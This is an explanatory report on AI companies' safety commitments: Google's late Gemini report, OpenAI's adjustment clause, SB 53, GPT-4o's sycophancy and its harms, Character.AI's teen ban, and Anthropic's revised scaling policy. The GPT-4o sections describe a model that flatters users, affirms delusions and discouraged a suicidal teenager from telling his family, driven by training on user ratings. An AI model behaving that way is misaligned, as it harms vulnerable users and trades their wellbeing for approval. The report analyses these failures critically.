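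Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible reasons for the delay. Google might not have finished its tests before the release, or it might have finished them and held back the results until the model was out of preview. Doshi's statement fits the second explanation, but nobody outside Google could check it. The difference mattered to people using the model in those weeks, because under the first explanation they were using a model that Google had not finished testing.

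There is some evidence that Google had been putting speed ahead of internal concerns. Transformer, citing an investigation by Wired, reported that several people who reviewed Google's products had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns about launches. Google did add new roles to its trust and safety teams after the complaints.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, through the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to disclose who the outside testers are and when they did their work.

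Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, check its models "as part of our development process". It also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March. The institute's work could improve later versions but came too late to stop the launch.

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI says that Google broke the spirit of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke its commitment to explain the role of governments. The second charge is stronger. A company can assess a model before release and write up the results afterward, as Google says it did. But in April Google wouldn't tell Fortune whether any government had tested the model, and it answered only in August, when TIME asked. The pledges quoted in these disputes set no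 publication deadline, so Google could call the accusation "inaccurate" even though it published weeks late. The late publication was a lapse, though a fairly mild one if the tests really were complete.

Other developers also published safety reports that were late or thin, or published none. OpenAI published its report for Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", though it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Meta's report on Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first card. By late August, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

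Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card and a separate report under its safety framework at launch in November 2025. Criticism may have helped, but by then California had also passed a law that would soon require such reports.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause, step by step

A developer is less likely to need to break its requirements if it writes them loosely enough. OpenAI's April 2025 framework included a section on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. The idea is reasonable, because if anyone can already get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters prevent fewer attacks but cost just as much to run.

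The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model with *Critical* capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI has to have safeguards in place even while developing it. Under the clause, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires at either level, but it has to go through five steps.

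1. *A rival acts.* Another frontier developer must have developed or released a model with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In its public summary, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company mentions only a release. The full text is broader, and a model that a rival merely keeps in its laboratory could be enough.
2. *OpenAI confirms it.* The company must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The framework doesn't define what counts as proof, which could be hard to get if the rival hasn't released its model.
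3. *OpenAI assesses the overall risk.* It may lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI sets no number for this.
4. *OpenAI tells the public.* It must acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It doesn't have to do so in advance.
5. *OpenAI stays ahead of the rival.* Its safeguards must remain more protective than those of the other developer, and it must share information to support that claim.

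These conditions are stricter than some reporting suggested. Kahn and Nolan wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. A competitor's release alone does not meet the conditions. Critics still saw the clause as an invitation to copy the least careful company. The critics Fortune (2025) quoted included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Other experts praised OpenAI for saying openly what it might do.

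The main weakness is that OpenAI makes the decision itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree to it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. None of the listed conditions applies to this judgment, so OpenAI could judge weaker safeguards sufficient because of a rival's model without formally adjusting its requirements.

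### How Google and Meta treated the same problem

Google and Meta had both published frameworks in February 2025 that also took rivals' actions into account. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the looser of the two on this point. Google argued that some protections do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not tie this to a particular dangerous release or promise to stay more protective than other developers, so it could have justified not adopting the protocols by pointing to the general state of the industry.

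Meta built a comparison with rivals' models into its definition of danger. Under its Frontier AI Framework, a model reached the most serious level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a rival released a model that did the same, Meta's model would hardly be unique and could fall below the threshold. Meta would then have no adjustment to announce, because no one there would have decided to lower a safeguard.

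OpenAI's framework is less prone to this kind of drift. It defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model doesn't change which of OpenAI's models count as dangerous. Only the required safeguards can change. Anthropic's RSP also had an escape clause at the time.

### Three developers lower their safeguards in turn

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models that each block 99% of dangerous requests. Alder and Birch must, under their own policies, announce any cut to their safeguards and stay more protective than the rival that prompted it, while Cedar has no such rule. An attacker tries the same request once on each model, and the attempts are independent.

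| What happens | Alder blocks | Birch blocks | Cedar blocks | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts out careful | 99% | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Cedar cuts its filters to launch sooner | 99% | 99% | 90% | 12% |
| Birch responds | 99% | 91% | 90% | 19% |
| Alder responds | 92% | 91% | 90% | 25% |
| Cedar cuts again to regain its advantage | 92% | 91% | 80% | 33% |
| Birch responds | 92% | 81% | 80% | 40% |
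| Alder responds | 82% | 81% | 80% | 47% |

Alder and Birch follow the rule about staying ahead at every step and announce every cut. Their filters still end up stopping about four requests in five, and an attacker's chance of success rises from 3% to almost 50%. Staying ahead of a careless rival is a weak condition because the rival's safeguards determine how low the others can go. The rule would stop the decline in safeguards only if it also applied to Cedar, which, as the least careful of the three, could not then make its second cut.

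The condition on overall risk could stop Alder and Birch much earlier. Birch's first cut raises the attacker's chance from 12% to 19%, which is surely a meaningful increase, so Birch should have kept its filters at 99%. Birch could reply that an attacker who can try Cedar's model a hundred times will get through anyway, so its own filters make almost no difference. That depends on how quickly Cedar bans suspicious accounts and whether Cedar's model is as capable as Birch's. Birch might not know either of these things, and it has a financial reason to assume the worst about Cedar.

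A developer could make the condition harder to weaken by measuring overall risk from a fixed date, as OpenAI already does for biological capability with its 2021 baseline. Alder and Birch would then have to compare every cut with the original 3%, rather than with the risk remaining after the previous cut. An outside assessor would also help.

In practice, the pressure doesn't always weaken safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards after a serious incident, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Companies may choose to do better than the rules allow them to.

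### Scoring companies on their promises

Individual scandals reveal little about which companies generally keep their word, so researchers have tried to score the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

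A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections they were looking for. The company may still protect its weights, and one with excellent security may have good reasons to keep quiet about it. The average also covers very different businesses, from OpenAI to the design software company Adobe. A company can also score highly after rushed testing. OpenAI earned the top mark even though it had squeezed the GPT-4o tests into a week, because companies get credit for publishing the results and outsiders usually can't see how long the tests took. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

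The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies under 35 headings, using public documents and a questionnaire it sent them. A panel of eight experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, which included Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

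Expert graders can notice when a long document contains little substance, which a scoring sheet may miss. But another panel might have graded differently, and companies that answer the questionnaire can give the experts more to credit. The institute also isn't neutral, since it campaigns against the race to build such systems and its president had attacked OpenAI's clause. The ranking is more useful than the letter grades. Both assessments put OpenAI near the top and found wide gaps between companies that had made similar promises, which suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how a developer behaves.

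### What California has made compulsory

Since 1 January 2026, some of these promises have been legal duties in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most fully to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

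Google's 22-day delay would be hard to defend under SB 53, which counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might still call a release experimental, but it would have to explain why evaluating the model required giving hundreds of millions of people access. The GPT-4o case is less clear, because a company can finish a test in a week and still comply if its framework doesn't say how long the test should last.

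The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. OpenAI takes in more than that in an hour. But the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a court could demand internal records that no journalist would see.

SB 53 mainly targets lapses and leaves developers largely free to reframe their goals. A framework may still include a clause like OpenAI's. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

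## GPT-4o and Character.AI: user approval against user wellbeing, 2025 to 2026

California's law and OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o both focused on catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Doctors and families later linked GPT-4o to harm to individual users. The chatbot agreed with people too readily, and some of them became delusional or suicidal during long conversations with it. Many others loved it and came back every day, so fixing it could have hurt OpenAI's business even without a rival.

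Character.AI, a smaller company that isn't a frontier developer, lets customers chat with invented characters. It faced a similar conflict over teenage users and went further than OpenAI by taking the product away from them.

### How training on user ratings produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human raters, so that their answers look better without being better. Flattery is the most obvious form. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

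The problem can arise in the last stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the developer's software scores them using several "reward signals". One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users liked it. The developer decides how much each signal counts toward the score. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

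Suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the developer's main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6. After enough rounds of training with equal weights, the model produces flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it. The user rates the answer within seconds of reading it, but he may not learn for a year that the café was a bad idea.

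OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' preferences well before 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe. But the effect on daily use, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump", was hard to give up.

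### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass before launch. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

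While developing a GPT-4o update in the spring of 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and trained it on newer data. Each change looked useful by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then put the best candidates through its usual checks. Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people liked a candidate that employees called HH. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back each day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. Three employees said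 the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In a slightly different account, OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

In both accounts, OpenAI had to choose between launching a version that had done well in every measurement and holding it back because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the version and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

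The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which was much the same thing the training had rewarded. If the training had pushed HH toward flattery, the test would still have shown happier users. The testers were the only people in the process who judged HH on something else.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. Fortune described one in which the chatbot encouraged a person who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

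OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second, published on 2 May, described the new reward signal and the decision to overrule testers. Companies rarely describe a bad launch decision so candidly, and much of the account matches what employees later told reporters.

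OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. These rules would have given Model Behavior a much stronger case against releasing HH. But OpenAI still decides whether an impression is serious enough to block a launch, and outsiders don't see the ones it sets aside.

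### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI could undo the HH update in days because the fault was easy to notice and the company still had the old version. But that version, a late March update called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Removing the thumbs-up signal also didn't undo the earlier training on side-by-side choices.

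HH's praise for a cereal café was visible online, but people who were slowly losing touch with reality in private conversations didn't post screenshots to complain. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Altman and other executives had received emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, but the company did not know how common such conversations were.

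The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Among the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and died in April, before OpenAI released HH. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and said it was working to make the chatbot more supportive in a crisis.

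By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing of another person, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. The families accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. It also says nobody yet knows to what extent chatbots cause such crises or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

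After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Heidecke's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Psychosis and mania are also fairly common among people who never use a chatbot, so the first figure measures how many vulnerable people OpenAI serves and is little help in estimating how many it has harmed. That group is still very large, and OpenAI had only just begun to look for it.

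A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raises a more troubling question about how the company chose HH. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Either way, a developer that picks the version people return to most may be picking the one that appeals most to people who are struggling.

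### The removal and return of GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The new model flattered people less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

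OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning, and many users were furious. Some called GPT-5 cold, and one said OpenAI had killed a friend. Others cancelled their subscriptions, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman partly reversed the decision after a day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he said $20-a-month Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide for how long. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the standard menu for all paying users the following week, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

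OpenAI brought GPT-4o back although it had recently admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman also wrote that users' attachment to particular models made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. The return was a trade-off in which paying users could choose GPT-4o, while free users got the safer model.

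Bringing GPT-4o back was defensible. Adults can reasonably decide whom or what to talk to, and a person who relies on a chatbot for support may suffer if it suddenly disappears. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But Altman's test for keeping the model was how much people used it, which meant that stronger dependence would keep it available longer.

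### Growth targets after GPT-5

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy. In October it declared another over growth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company was under "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, four employees told the Times. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

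That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. OpenAI said an October update had led to 65% fewer responses that broke its mental health guidelines, and it had begun moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. Altman also said adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI was still working toward this in January 2026.

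OpenAI had once been stricter. In 2020 its researchers worried about people falling in love with Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI then, told the Times that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Losing Replika posed little commercial risk to OpenAI, which didn't yet have a consumer business of its own.

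In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. This kind of data had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interpreted the memo as a decision to raise engagement even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

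That answer is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, and ratings are useful evidence when an answer is wrong or unhelpful. The memo doesn't show that later models got worse. But after undoing one update, OpenAI still counted daily use as a measure of success, so its staff had the same reason as before to prefer a version that people found hard to stop using. Commercial pressure didn't ease either, as ChatGPT missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

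### The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had built some of GPT-4o's warmth into newer models. It did not mention safety as a reason, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain.

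The usage figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it and by then paying users had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers at first, and business customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

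This time OpenAI didn't back down. Users' attachment to the model had delayed its withdrawal by six months but didn't prevent it, probably because most users had since moved to newer models and far fewer subscriptions were at stake. The lawsuits may have mattered too, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit. OpenAI had still kept selling access to a model that Altman said in October was harming some users. Fifteen days was also short notice for people who had built a daily routine, or in some cases a romantic relationship, around the model.

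### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's risk came from the product itself, so going back to an older model couldn't solve the problem. Its users create characters, or pick ones that others have made, and talk with them for as long as they like. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with the app's chatbots, and his family sued the company in October 2024. On the day of the lawsuit, Character.AI announced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

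More families sued Character.AI over the following year. On 28 October 2025, two senators announced a bill to keep minors off AI companions. The next day, the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations with an artificial friend are themselves harmful, the company has to change what it offers, because better filters won't help.

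SiliconANGLE reported that the decision affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, or roughly 2 million people. The loss of revenue may have been smaller, since the app is mostly free, but teenagers who leave may not come back as paying adults. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC he hoped the move "raises the bar for everybody else". He had a commercial reason to hope so, because teenagers who could no longer chat on Character.AI could switch to another app.

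The company replaced chat for teenagers with "Stories", a guided format that Roth, in *Character.AI launches structured Stories feature for teens, restricts open-ended chats*, describes as a choose-your-own-adventure game. Teenagers could still make videos with the characters. This kept some of the entertainment and removed the endless private conversation, though some of the teenagers most attached to a character had presumably come for that conversation.

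Character.AI limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce this to zero over four weeks. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that even this might be too fast, and that teenagers who abruptly lost a companion could be at risk of self-harm. The danger increases the longer a company lets the attachment grow, so companies have reason to restrict access early and to do it gradually.

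Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force since 25 November, but how many teenagers it keeps out is much harder to tell. While the company was still preparing the change, the Welsh Government's education site Hwb noted that users typed in their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one. Character.AI promised new age checks, but *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported immediate doubts about them. A 15-year-old who had already told the app she was 20 wouldn't be counted in the 10% of users the company gave up. Effective checks would remove her too, so the company has a financial reason not to make them strict.

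## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, February 2026

Character.AI took open-ended chat away from teenagers and hoped that other companies would follow. Anthropic had made a larger commitment with the same hope in September 2023, when it promised to stop developing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still says that dangerous models need strong safeguards, but it now presents the strictest ones as measures the whole industry should adopt rather than ones it will adopt alone. This is an unusually open case of reframing, because Anthropic published the old text, the new text and its reasons.

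### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards models at those levels would need.

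Anthropic acknowledged that following its safety levels committed it to pausing development or holding back releases if it could build a more capable model before it could build the matching safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Anthropic has since explained that it hoped the policy would have four effects:

- *Pressure inside the company.* Staff would have to finish the safeguards before they could launch a model, so they would treat them as urgent.
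- *A race to the top.* Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws.
- *Agreement about risk.* When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
- *Help with the hardest safeguards.* Anthropic expected that it could not stop misuse by foreign states alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models became that capable.

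Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) how the RSP put pressure on Anthropic's staff. To meet ASL-3, engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and made sure that partners selling Claude used the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. He works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral source, but he is also candid about what went badly. If he is right, a promise to hold a model back can change how a company behaves even if it never has to do so.

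Anthropic also changed its rules several times in 2024 and 2025. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a weapon-maker was more likely to trick the model into helping. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement shortly before it put ASL-3 into effect that same month.

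### How the escape clause grew

The duty to pause always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it. Almost nothing a normal competitor did would have met that description.

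In version 2, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk level, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's adjustment clause of April 2025 was similar, but also required OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival.

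Anthropic's commitment to pause was conditional long before 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, that the exception applied in principle to all of Anthropic's commitments. But it was in a footnote, and Anthropic had to start from strict safeguards and justify any weakening of them. Under version 3.0, the company starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

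The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Suppose its new model crosses a threshold before the required security is ready, and Anthropic can't tell whether a rival has a similar unreleased model. Version 2 required Anthropic to pause unless it could show that the exception applied, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has clear evidence that it is ahead. Developers keep unreleased models secret, so this uncertainty is likely to be common.

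### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists four dangerous capabilities and, for each, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Show that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
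| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security that can stop state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access, for example inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and behavior and on how Anthropic monitors them | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
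| Automating AI research | Attempt ambitious security projects, keep and check records of all critical development work, and test models for unwanted aims | Show that neither state-backed users, nor employees up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee either. The gap between the recommendations and what Anthropic expects to do itself is widest for automated research, where it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Under the recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" for safety in each case. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one, and would prefer outside bodies to decide.

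Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy, and gave no reason. Cyber operations had only been a capability under assessment, but the omission soon looked unwise because Anthropic's models carried out real cyberattacks within months.

In place of the commitment to pause, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, which most developers say little about.

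The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether to continue. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, arguing that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board must also approve, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and say what the company has done to encourage regulation.

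Anthropic must get an outside review only if it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, and it has also removed so much from the public report that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold. The reviewers receive the report after the two executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers can't stop a release, though their comments could embarrass the company.

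Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its rivals:

- *If Anthropic is clearly ahead* with a model this capable, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- *If every rival at that level can make such an argument*, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it does.
- *If one rival has a much better safeguard* that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

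None of these requires a delay when most rivals are careful and one isn't, which is close to the situation Anthropic says it fears. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The new policy is looser than the article reported, because it doesn't require a competitor to have released anything.

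### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its biology tests couldn't settle whether its models were dangerous, and it was having the same problem with AI research. Version 2 had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

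The evidence partly clears Anthropic of the suspicion raised by removing a rule as its models approached the threshold. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, on the same day as its decision about the threshold. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said that staff had discussed a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025 and had seen similar drafts for at least three months. The drafts also make it unlikely that Anthropic rewrote the policy in response to the Pentagon's ultimatum over military use, which came on the day version 3.0 was released.

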